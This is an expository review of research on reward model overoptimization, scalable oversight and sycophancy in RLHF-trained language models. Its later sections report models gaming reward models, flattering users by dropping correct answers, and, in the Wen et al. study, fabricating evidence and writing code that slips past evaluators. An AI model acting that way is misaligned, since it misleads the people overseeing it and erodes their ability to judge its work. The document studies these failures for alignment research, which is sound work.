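Best-of-N sampling is a gentler way to optimize, and the formula for its KL divergence from the original model has a short derivation. Rank everything the model might write for a post by reward, and let $u$ be the probability that a random draft scores lower than a given output. For a single draft, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of $N$ drafts, its density is $N u^{N-1}$, because the other $N-1$ drafts must all rank lower. If no two drafts tie, averaging the logarithm of this density gives the KL divergence:

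$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 N u^{N-1}\log\left(N u^{N-1}\right)du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

For $N$ = 512, this is 6.24 − 0.998, or about 5.2. Other values show how slowly the distance grows:

| Drafts per summary | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 8 | 1.2 |
| 512 | 5.2 |
| 2,048 | 6.6 |
| 3.3 million | 14 |
| 485 million | 19 |

Stiennon and colleagues tested best-of-$N$ with $N$ up to 2,048. Their PPO policies with β at 0.05 ended at divergences of 14 to 19, and best-of-$N$ would need millions of drafts to diverge that far.

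These distances exaggerate how much harder PPO had optimized the reward, since labelers rated the two methods about equally at the same predicted reward. A policy can change in many ways unrelated to the reward, and all of them add to the KL divergence.

### A large reward model in place of people

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses to InstructGPT prompts, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-N or PPO, and checked the results with the gold model.

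One of their test questions was a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? From 10 drafts, a proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge", which is correct. From 100 drafts, it picked a description of a tornado. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Scores for single questions jump around, but averages over many questions follow smooth curves:

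$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

$R$ is the gold score relative to the starting policy's average, and $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence. The coefficient $\alpha$ describes how quickly quality rises at first, and $\beta$ describes how quickly the gains diminish. Each method has its own values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL coefficient. The curve for reinforcement learning is infinitely steep at $d = 0$, so it probably doesn't hold very close to the starting policy.

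Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to $N$ = 1,000, then tested it with up to 60,000 drafts. This makes the fit more convincing than if they had chosen the formula after seeing all the data.

To find where quality peaks, set the derivative of each formula to zero. That gives $\alpha - 2\beta d = 0$ for best-of-N and $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta = 0$ for reinforcement learning, and so:

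| | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance $d$ at the peak | $\alpha/2\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Gold score at the peak | $\alpha^2/4\beta$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |

(A caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the highest best-of-N score, but that is the distance at which the highest score occurs.)

As an illustration, take reinforcement learning with $\alpha$ = 1 and $\beta$ = 0.4. The peak is at $d = e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5, which is a KL divergence of 20:

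| KL divergence | Distance $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 3 | 1.68 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.79 |
| 250 | 15.8 | −1.65 |

This policy would be worse at a divergence of 250 than the one it started from. The curve is fairly flat around the peak, though, so stopping at a divergence of 9 would still achieve 94% of the best possible gain. It therefore makes sense to stop early when the position of the peak is uncertain.

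Larger proxies could be optimized further before the score peaked. For reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ stayed about the same as the proxy grew, while $\beta$ fell steadily. In the example above, reducing $\beta$ from 0.4 to 0.3 would move the peak from a divergence of 20 to one of 106 and raise the best score from 1.8 to 3.1.

More data helped too, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, the proxies did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not improve the gold score, while training on 8,000 different comparisons gave a much higher score. There was also weak evidence that two proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons resist overoptimization about equally, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on.

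The size of the policy mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This is mildly reassuring about training a 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT against a 6-billion-parameter reward model, but the experiment covered only two policy sizes, both far below 175 billion.

### Why quality eventually falls

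Random errors in the proxy are not enough to explain the fall. Suppose each proxy score is the sum of a response's true quality and an unrelated error, and that both follow normal distributions with the same variance. A response that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, only 1 point better than average. More generally, the real share of a predicted gain is:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

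The proxy's predictions are too optimistic in this case, but choosing responses with higher scores still improves quality on average. Gao and colleagues therefore suspect that the decline comes mainly from outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, a proxy may keep rewarding length long after it stops helping. The researchers interpret $\alpha$ as reflecting the random errors and $\beta$ as reflecting the failures on unfamiliar text, which would explain why larger and presumably more robust proxies have a lower $\beta$.

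Gao and colleagues didn't expect their experiments to capture policies that actively manipulate a reward model, because their models weren't capable enough to do this. They warned that the fitted laws might not hold for systems that can.

Accuracy alone can't rule out exploitation. Canale cites a theorem about pairs of rewards for which no change of policy could ever raise one while lowering the other. If every possible policy counts, this holds only when one of the rewards is constant, apart from the trivial case in which both rank all policies identically. That is a very demanding condition, as a small example shows:

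| Response | True quality | Predicted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0 | 0 |
| Fair | 1 | 1.5 |
| Good | 2 | 2 |

This reward model ranks the responses perfectly. A policy that gives the good response 60% of the time and the poor one 40% of the time averages 1.2 in both predicted reward and true quality. A policy that always gives the fair response averages 1.5 in predicted reward but only 1 in true quality, so switching from the first policy to the second raises predicted reward while lowering true quality. Further training would eventually lead to the good response here, but it might not if the ranking were imperfect.

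### What a KL penalty can and cannot do

Most of the experiments by Gao and colleagues used no KL penalty. When they added one and varied its size, the gold score at any given KL divergence stayed the same. A larger penalty only made the policy settle closer to its starting point, much as stopping training early would. The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given KL divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores.

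The researchers cautioned that the result might depend heavily on their training settings. PPO's limit on each update also slows the policy's movement. This seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, but they couldn't explain why.

If the result holds more widely, the penalty in the 2020 project was useful mainly because it kept the policy from moving too far from the supervised model. It would not have made the summaries better than those of an unpenalized policy at the same distance. The penalty is still useful when consulting people throughout training is too expensive, but its coefficient has to suit the reward model.

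In theory, a KL penalty offers almost no protection against over-optimization when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. This means that very large errors are rare, but their probability falls more slowly than exponentially as their size grows.

Suppose the chance that an error exceeds $r$ is $1/r^2$, so that one of the reference policy's outputs in 100 million has an error above 10,000. Now imagine a policy that writes such outputs 1% of the time and otherwise behaves exactly like the reference. Its KL divergence is at most:

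$$0.01 \times \log(10^8) \approx 0.18$$

With β at 0.05, the penalty would be less than 0.01 points, while the average predicted reward would rise by about 100 points or more. If the errors are unrelated to quality, people would like the outputs no better than before. Rarer outputs with larger errors would allow the predicted reward to rise further at an even smaller divergence.

Thinner tails prevent this. If the chance of an error above $r$ is $e^{-r}$, equally rare outputs have errors of only about 18 or more. Writing them 1% of the time would add about 0.2 points, roughly equal to the KL divergence it uses.

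The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty has the same problem. It divides by the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference policy's outputs, which is infinite for heavy-tailed errors, so no best policy exists. Limiting output length makes the number of outputs finite, so a best policy does exist, but it could still produce mostly worthless text. Training would also have to find such rare outputs before exploiting them, and 2,048 random drafts would almost never include one. The calculation is therefore more useful as a reason not to treat a small KL divergence as proof that a policy is safe than as a forecast of what training will produce.

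### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports overoptimization in DPO and similar methods, even though DPO trains a policy directly on comparisons and has no separate reward model to exploit. The researchers measured quality by how often GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, preferred a policy's outputs to human-written ones. The formula that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning fit these win rates well, with about half the typical error of a quadratic curve.

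One likely cause is that DPO can raise the probability of text that labelers never compared. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also notes that DPO's implicit reward matches what people want less closely at higher KL divergences.

Model size seems to matter more with these methods than it did for Gao and colleagues' policies. Canale cites a finding that a 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimizes less than a 1-billion-parameter one. The two results are compatible because in DPO the policy also serves as the reward model. A larger policy is therefore also a larger implicit reward model, and larger reward models are harder to overoptimize.

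### Length as a worked case

Researchers have known about one particular bias since the summarization experiments. When Stiennon and colleagues tested small improvements to summaries, how often reward models and people favored the edited version depended on whether the edit had made the summary shorter or longer:

| Effect of the edit | 1.3-billion reward model | 6.7-billion reward model | People |
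|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter summary | 63.6% | 66.0% | 76.2% |
| Longer summary | 86.8% | 89.2% | 88.6% |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. For the larger model and shorter summaries, the main text gives 62.6%, compared with 76.4% for people, and doesn't explain why this differs from the appendix. By either figure, when an edit shortened a summary, the reward model preferred the improved version less often than people did, by at least 10 percentage points. When an edit lengthened it, the model and people preferred the improved version about equally often. People also preferred the edited version less often when it was shorter, perhaps because those edits were smaller improvements, but the drop was much larger for the reward models.

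The bias toward longer summaries looks harmless in ordinary comparisons, but it can do damage in training because a policy can make all its outputs longer. Between two summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model, labelers chose the longer one about 57% of the time, and the larger reward model scored it higher about 60% of the time. In 2020, the 48-token limit kept the damage small.

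InstructGPT could write up to 1,000 tokens, so it had far more room to exploit such a bias. Gao and colleagues mention that in other experiments with the InstructGPT setup, optimized policies wrote very long answers even when a short one would have been better.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that penalizing length directly in DPO-style training changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate but did not stop overoptimization, and may even have made it worse. Smaller models, and those with less room to move from the reference model, relied more on simple features like length. Length may therefore be just the easiest error for a policy to exploit and for researchers to notice, and other errors remain after it is corrected.

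### Ensembles of reward models

Comparing several reward models may reveal errors that nobody has named in advance. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. The five should disagree more often on unfamiliar text, and a large disagreement suggests that a high score may be a mistake.

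The researchers tried three ways of combining the scores: taking the average, taking the lowest, and taking the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Suppose the five models score two responses as follows, with a penalty of half the variance:

| Response | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| B | 1, 1, 1, 1, 8 | 2.4 | 1 | −1.5 |

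One faulty model is enough to put response B ahead on the average. Both of the more cautious rules choose A.

The experiment used a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, proxy reward models with 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and a gold model with 7 billion. Because people disagree about comparisons, the researchers also ran a version in which they reversed 25% of the labels.

The two cautious rules showed no overoptimization in best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 drafts, with or without the reversed labels. Simple averaging still overoptimized when labels were noisy. With proxies of 44 million parameters, ensembles improved the final gold score over single reward models by about 30% when labels were clean and about 75% when they were noisy.

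Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. The cautious rules reduced it, but eliminated it only after the researchers added a small KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01, which barely reduced quality. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to prevent overoptimization, and that noticeably lowered the final score. The cautious rules and the KL penalty therefore work better together, at least in this setup.

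Larger reward models and more data added to the gains from ensembles. An ensemble doesn't require pretraining a larger model, only fine-tuning several copies of an existing one, but it has to compute five scores for each output instead of one.

Ensembles can't do much about errors that all their members share. The five models start from the same pretrained model and learn from the same labels, so if labelers consistently favor long answers, all five will probably score long answers too high, and their scores will agree. Reversing a quarter of the labels at random doesn't test this, because random mistakes don't consistently favor any kind of answer.

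Another approach is to use generative reward models, which write their judgments as text instead of only producing a number. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* also discusses scaling laws for these models. Written reasons may be easier for people to check, but a policy trained against those judgments can still learn to exploit their mistakes.

### Fresh comparisons in repeated rounds

Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes addresses the problem of unfamiliar text more directly. Gao and colleagues used their fitted law to estimate how much this might help. Suppose training covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same throughout and the distances simply add up, each round contributes:

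$$\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right)$$

Adding up all $k$ rounds gives:

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

Repeating the process for $k$ rounds therefore adds $\beta d \log k$ to the score. With $\alpha$ = 1, $\beta$ = 0.4 and a distance of 10, a single round is well past its peak and scores 0.8. Two rounds would score 3.6 and four would score 6.3.

These estimates are optimistic. Gao and colleagues didn't test the prediction, and it must fail for large $k$ because the law breaks down at very short distances. Even under the formula, each extra round adds less than the one before. The survey on reward hacking also describes retraining on updated human feedback as slowing overoptimization, but with diminishing gains.

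New rounds help with text that earlier reward models had not seen, but each new reward model still makes random errors, so $\alpha$ doesn't improve.

In the summarization project, another round of comparisons meant that the final reward models were trained on summaries about as far from the supervised model's as those the final policies wrote. The KL penalty alone could not have achieved this, because it can only hold a policy back from text unlike the reward model's training data.

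### How much optimization the data can support

A KL limit should presumably depend on how much the reward model has learned. Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped but could not fit a clean law to the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. The gain in quality grows roughly as:

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

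Here $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence the policy may use. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit.

Their theory treats writing a response as picking from a large pool whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. For any positive number $t$, a standard inequality limits the average gain to:

$$\frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

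The best choice of $t$ is $\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, which gives a limit of $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Best-of-512 sampling with a perfect reward model comes close to this limit: its KL divergence of 5.2 allows a gain of at most 3.2 standard deviations, and the best of 512 normal draws is on average about 3.0 standard deviations above the mean.

The number of comparisons also limits how much a policy can improve. $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ responses and give no information about the rest, so no policy can do better than choose the best of those $2M$. If response quality is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected gain over an average response is at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2M)}$, and less if only some of the responses are relevant to a given prompt. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL limit should grow with the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons.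 A tighter limit leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, while a looser one risks overoptimization.

$\sqrt{\log M}$ grows very slowly. Doubling the 64,832 comparisons in the Reddit dataset would raise it by only 3%. Doubling the gain would take about $2 \times 10^{19}$ comparisons, the fourth power of 64,832. The 2020 finding that doubling the data raised a reward model's accuracy by only 1.1 percentage points is consistent with this slow growth.

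To test the law, the researchers sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and made up to 300,000 pairwise comparisons. They trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on labels from a reward model with 70 billion parameters. The law explained between 97% and 99% of the variation in performance, with clean or noisy labels, and fit much better than formulas in which the gain grows in proportion to $M$ or its square root.

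This work covers the best achievable gain more fully than the decline beyond it. In the theory, comparisons give no information about responses outside the dataset, whereas a real reward model generalizes to them, sometimes badly. The limit of $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ also depends on the thin tails of the normal distribution. For heavy-tailed quantities, the same inequality gives no finite limit, which is why a small KL divergence can allow a huge rise in a reward model's errors.

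### What a synthetic gold standard leaves out

A gold reward model can score thousands of outputs at almost no cost, so researchers can fit curves and compare remedies. But Gao and colleagues point out that reward models may make similar mistakes, in which case the experimental results might not carry over to human judgments. For instance, if the gold model and the proxy both overrate long answers, the measured quality will keep rising as the answers get longer.

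In the paper's riddle example, the proxy's pick from 30,000 drafts was an answer about a pothole that lets water into its cavity and damages passing vehicles. The gold model scored this answer at 0.55, higher than the 0.48 it gave to "A sponge", the pick from 10 drafts. A person who knew the riddle would prefer "A sponge".

The fitted laws are therefore better evidence for the general shape of overoptimization, and for which remedies help, than for the exact distance at which people would begin to object. The 2020 curve was based on human judgments, but it covers only one reward model and one task with very short outputs.

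Even human judgment is an imperfect standard, because people can prefer something that only looks right. Gao and colleagues cite a simulated robot hand from the 2017 work on human feedback that learned to look as if it were grasping a ball when it was not. An overoptimization curve based on the judgments of people who believed the hand was grasping the ball would have shown this behavior as an improvement.

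## Experiments on tasks that labelers cannot judge well

Stiennon and colleagues expected human judgment to become a weaker guide as models improved. An invented fact in a summary usually does little harm, and a person can catch it by reading the original. But they thought that more capable systems, doing more important work, would make subtler and more dangerous mistakes. One remedy they suggested was to train models to help people evaluate outputs quickly and accurately. This is a form of scalable oversight, which means methods that help people supervise work they could not judge well unaided.

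The InstructGPT researchers acknowledged that they were not directly facing the problems that arise only with superhuman systems. Improving the models they had gave them clear evidence of what worked, and they regarded RLHF as a building block for several proposed ways of supervising superhuman systems. Their data collection mostly avoided tasks that labelers could not judge well, because they generally told labelers to skip items outside their expertise. The reward model therefore learned mainly from tasks that labelers believed they could judge.

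### Summarizing books in pieces

To judge a summary of a novel, a labeler would normally have to read the novel. Wu and colleagues estimated that this would cost more than 50 times as much per judgment as their method, which divides the task into parts that a person can check quickly.

In "Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback", OpenAI researchers split each book into short passages and had a model summarize each one. They then joined the summaries, had the model summarize the result, and repeated the process until a single summary remained. At tenfold compression, three rounds would turn 100,000 words into 100. The model also received earlier summaries from the same level, which gave it some context for the story so far. Labelers judged each output only against the text the model had been given, which at the upper levels consisted of other summaries. The researchers also told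 labelers to consider length, partly to keep the model from always writing as much as the limit allowed.

For the final test, the researchers chose the 40 most popular books of 2020 on the website Goodreads, which the model could not have seen in training. Two labelers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's. They gave just over 5% of the best 175-billion-parameter model's summaries a 6 out of 7, and just over 15% a 5. On average, the model's summaries were much worse than the labelers', and they often read like lists of events.

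Some errors came from dividing books into passages. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand, and the model summarized this as a marriage proposal. The rest of the chapter makes clear that the request was for a dance. A labeler checking the summary against the passage alone would have had little reason to object. The same problem arises when details that seem minor in one chapter matter later, as in a mystery.

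Errors also accumulated from one level to the next, and whole-book summaries received much lower ratings than summaries at any single step. Training on every level did no better than training on only the opening section of each book, although it should have helped, and the last large model trained on all levels was noticeably worse than the one before it. The project made supervision practical by replacing the judgment of whether a book summary was good with a series of easier judgments, but doing well on those did not produce a good summary of the whole book.

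The same project also ran a test that Stiennon and colleagues had been unable to afford. It compared human feedback with imitation, using careful work from the same labelers for both. On summaries of opening passages, a 6-billion-parameter model trained on 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons was about as good as one trained on 10,000 demonstrations. With 10,000 of each, it was clearly better than a model trained on 20,000 demonstrations. Comparisons took a third as long to collect as demonstrations, so the better model needed only about two thirds of the labelers' time. Feedback therefore had an advantage over imitation only once the model was already fairly good.

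### Critiques of summaries

Another way to help labelers is to show them where an answer might be wrong, because checking a claimed error is often easier than finding one. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI models to imitate critiques that labelers had written of summaries. Each summary answered a question about a text, such as what its setting was.

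In the main experiment, labelers listed as many faults in an answer as they could, either alone or with eight critiques from the model. Some answers came from the model and some from people. For a third group, people deliberately wrote answers with a flaw that was hard to detect and recorded what it was. This gave the researchers something to check the labelers' work against:

| | Without critiques | With critiques |
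|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Listed faults that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid faults listed per answer | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The first two rows show that assisted labelers found more real flaws, while the share of reported flaws that were invalid barely changed. This means they were not simply accepting whatever the model suggested. The rates for planted flaws each have a standard error of 5 points, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. But assisted labelers still missed more than half of the planted flaws.

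Helping labelers find faults did not clearly improve their comparisons, which are the data a reward model learns from. Saunders and colleagues had tried comparisons first, using the combined judgment of five unassisted people as the standard. Critiques written by people improved a labeler's accuracy. Critiques written by the model made the work faster, but the gain in accuracy was too small to distinguish from noise, and the researchers dropped the experiment. One of their published samples suggests how a labeler can recognize a fault without lowering the answer's rating. The answer said that soldiers had taken a girl's mother, when they had taken her father. An assisted labeler marked this as a critical error and still rated the answer 7 out of 7.

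The researchers also tested whether models could put into words the flaws they could detect. They compared two ways for a model to choose between two answers. In the first, the model estimated how likely each answer was to contain a flaw. In the second, it wrote a critique of each answer, and people judged how serious the criticism was. On the summaries, the first method chose better answers, and the gap remained in larger models. Labelers can act only on what a critic writes, so flaws that a model detects but doesn't describe can't help them supervise.

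These summaries were not very hard to judge. Labelers needed at most about ten minutes for each, which left limited room for improvement.

### Critics that find bugs in code

Two years later, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tried the idea on real programming tasks from ChatGPT's training data. They used RLHF to train their critic, a GPT-4-family model called CriticGPT, from people's ratings of critiques.

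If people can't find a bug, they may not be able to tell a correct critique from a false one that sounds expert. The researchers therefore paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe them. The contractors were asked to keep only bugs that an existing critic model missed at least once in three attempts. They then rated new critiques of the altered code, already knowing what was wrong with it. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in automated tests, probably because people agreed less about which critiques of that code were good.

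In one example, a program was supposed to open only files inside "/safedir". It checked whether the file's path began with that text, so files in "/safedir2" would have passed too. CriticGPT pointed out the weakness and suggested a safer check.

Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human-written ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs and 63% of the time on errors ChatGPT had made on its own. The second figure is more relevant to everyday use, though this set contained only errors that a person had already caught. The human critics reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per critique, so haste doesn't explain the result. They wrote fewer comments than the models and sometimes didn't know the software libraries involved.

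CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist, much more often than people did. When asked for longer critiques, it found more real bugs but also reported more false ones. Contractors who edited its critiques were more thorough than contractors working alone, and made fewer false claims than the model alone. McAleese and colleagues could not say which balance of missed and invented bugs would be best for training.

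OpenAI's researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a labeler had rated "flawless", most of which involved no code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer and the critique, and in 24% of these cases lowered the rating substantially. Without critiques, a second person gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic reported a problem. Some of the difference may come from the critic's ability to pick out doubtful answers, and some from reviewers accepting bad criticism. Even so, the result suggests that OpenAI's ordinary labeling had missed a fair number of serious errors.

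The most useful test would be to train one model on ordinary labels and another on labels made with a critic's help, then compare the two. McAleese and colleagues said this was too expensive and assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better models. They also said it might not, because a critic can introduce its own consistent biases, which would not average out as labelers' random mistakes largely do.

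### Sycophancy in preference data

Subtle bugs are hard to judge because finding them takes skill and time. People also judge badly when an answer tells them what they already believe. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy.

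The assistants praised an argument, poem or mathematical solution more when the user claimed to like it or to have written it. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", they often apologized and sometimes switched to a wrong answer. Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user suggested a wrong answer, even while saying they were unsure, accuracy fell by up to 27%. If a user attributed a John Donne poem to Sylvia Plath, an assistant might discuss it as Plath's even though it could identify the real author.

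The researchers looked for a cause in 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness data that Anthropic published in 2022. GPT-4 described how the two responses in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's views. A simple statistical model then predicted the labeler's choice from those features and was right 71.3% of the time on held-out comparisons. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data did about as well, so the features captured most of what could be predicted.

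Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of a labeler's choice, though not always the best. Labelers also tended to prefer truthful responses. No single feature changed the chance that a response was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. But with a KL coefficient as low as InstructGPT's, even a modest majority of labelers favoring one kind of response can push the policy strongly toward it, despite the influence of other features such as truthfulness.

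Optimizing against the reward model for Claude 2, a later Anthropic assistant, increased some forms of sycophancy and decreased others. But best-of-N sampling with this reward model gave less truthful answers than best-of-N sampling with a version of it prompted to expect a user who wants the truth. The reward model could evidently recognize truthful answers better than its ordinary scores suggested.

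Anthropic's workers judged replies to their own messages, so any beliefs a response flattered were their own. InstructGPT's labelers may have been less susceptible to flattery, but Sharma and colleagues analyzed only Anthropic's data, so we can't tell from their result how much it matters whether labelers judge replies to their own messages.

Newer measurements suggest that preferences may not be the whole cause of sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) followed five families of models through 13 saved stages, from pretraining through supervised fine-tuning and preference training to release. The tendency to drop an answer when the user objected was largely absent from pretrained models but present at every later stage. It therefore seems to begin during assistant training, but not necessarily with preference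 training, since supervised fine-tuning comes first. When the user's objection named an alternative answer, most of the trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. Yao and colleagues also found a second kind of sycophancy with a different origin, and note that earlier work had detected sycophancy in pretrained models.

What these tests measure is also in some doubt. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identified five ways of measuring sycophancy and criticized the research for not asking how people perceive the responses. Sycophancy is hard to separate from related behavior, since an assistant that reconsiders when challenged may be flattering the user or giving reasonable weight to an objection. The criticism applies less when a model abandons a correct answer, because the loss of accuracy can be measured whatever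 users think of it.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues called for concrete examples of flawed human supervision producing models that mislead their supervisors. Wen, Zhong and colleagues supplied some in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained models with PPO on two tasks with known answers, then tested whether people could still tell right outputs from wrong ones.

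The first task used questions about passages averaging 5,000 tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it against two reward models. One learned from people who had no time limit when evaluating answers and arguments for this kind of question. The other learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare responses from two AI models.

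The second task was programming. There were too few human evaluations to train a reward model, so the researchers designed a reward to imitate how people had checked programs in a pilot study. Those people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests available. This reward agreed with people's judgments nearly as well as people agreed with each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

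For the evaluation, 35 experienced readers had 3 minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students with Python experience had 10 minutes to judge each program. The readers could consult the passage, and the students could run the code and write their own tests. They did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF, never saw the same question twice, and earned more for correct judgments.

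Wen and colleagues measured evaluator error by comparing these judgments with a more reliable standard. The standard was the answer chosen by three to five people with no time limit for the questions, and a full set of tests, 34 on average, for the programs. The error rate is the share of judgments that disagreed with the standard, and the false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as correct. The researchers calculated the false positive rate only on problems that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. Otherwise, a model that had learned to avoid obvious mistakes would have seemed more misleading because its remaining mistakes were harder to spot.

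| Task and reward | Change in approval | Error rate before and after | False positive rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | Rose by 18.3 points |

The models' accuracy hardly improved in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators ended up wrong more often than if they had guessed at random. They also became more confident in some of their wrong judgments.

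The trained question-answering model invented evidence or quoted selectively and built consistent arguments for false conclusions. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that avoided the common errors people look for but failed on less obvious inputs. Nobody had asked either model to deceive. A method that had detected deliberately sabotaged code almost perfectly in another experiment did no better than chance in this one.

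The time limits make these results less general than the title suggests. A 5,000-token passage is roughly 3,750 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. Evaluators could not have read it in three, so they had to rely on the model's argument. More time would probably have reduced the errors but probably not eliminated them, since the contractors who reviewed ChatGPT's code for McAleese and colleagues took about 50 minutes and still missed many bugs.

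The tasks may also have been too hard for such small models. A policy that can't find more right answers can raise its reward only by making wrong ones look better. In the 2020 summarization experiments, the policy could raise its reward by actually writing better summaries, and at first it did. The danger Wen and colleagues describe is therefore greatest where a model has reached the limit of its ability but can still become more persuasive.

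In the 2020 experiment on overoptimization, labelers could recognize the damage. Here, the people who were supposed to detect the problem approved more of the outputs, so an approval rate like the one OpenAI used to evaluate InstructGPT would have risen, which would have looked like an improvement.

### Did RLHF in products help oversight?

The InstructGPT researchers thought using RLHF in a product helped safety research. It let them test alignment methods on real customers' tasks, and it cost little compared with pretraining. Critics replied that RLHF mainly made language models more marketable, and so sped up the development of systems nobody yet knew how to supervise.

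Paul Christiano, who had led the 2020 summarization team, defended the early research in a January 2023 essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that researchers could hardly make progress on harder alignment problems before they had a basic method working. More ambitious proposals also need many of the same parts. In debate, for example, two models argue opposite sides and a person judges between them, so the models still have to learn from human judgments.

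Christiano thought the research had sped up AI development only slightly. He argued that imitation worked nearly as well, and that ChatGPT would have had a similar effect if OpenAI had trained it on good example conversations. Avoiding RLHF, he thought, would also have led people to underestimate what models could do and made later progress more abrupt. But he did not defend all work on RLHF, and he rejected the assumption that progress on it is automatically progress on alignment.

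In the comments on the essay, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disputed the claim about imitation. He thought good example conversations would have been much harder to produce, and that RLHF gave developers finer control over what a chatbot said. A lack of such control had been a major problem for earlier chatbots. Christiano replied that those chatbots had failed mainly because the models underneath were much weaker.

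The experiments give Habryka some support. Labelers clearly preferred InstructGPT to its imitation-trained counterpart, and Wu and colleagues found that comparisons became the better use of labelers' time as models improved. But both results concern the quality of outputs. The size of the acceleration depends on how much later a chatbot trained by imitation would have appeared and how many fewer people would have used it, and neither result shows this.

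There is clearer evidence for the other half of Christiano's case, that RLHF was a step toward better oversight. CriticGPT was trained with RLHF, and the book project used RLHF at every level. None of these experiments can determine whether those benefits outweigh any acceleration.

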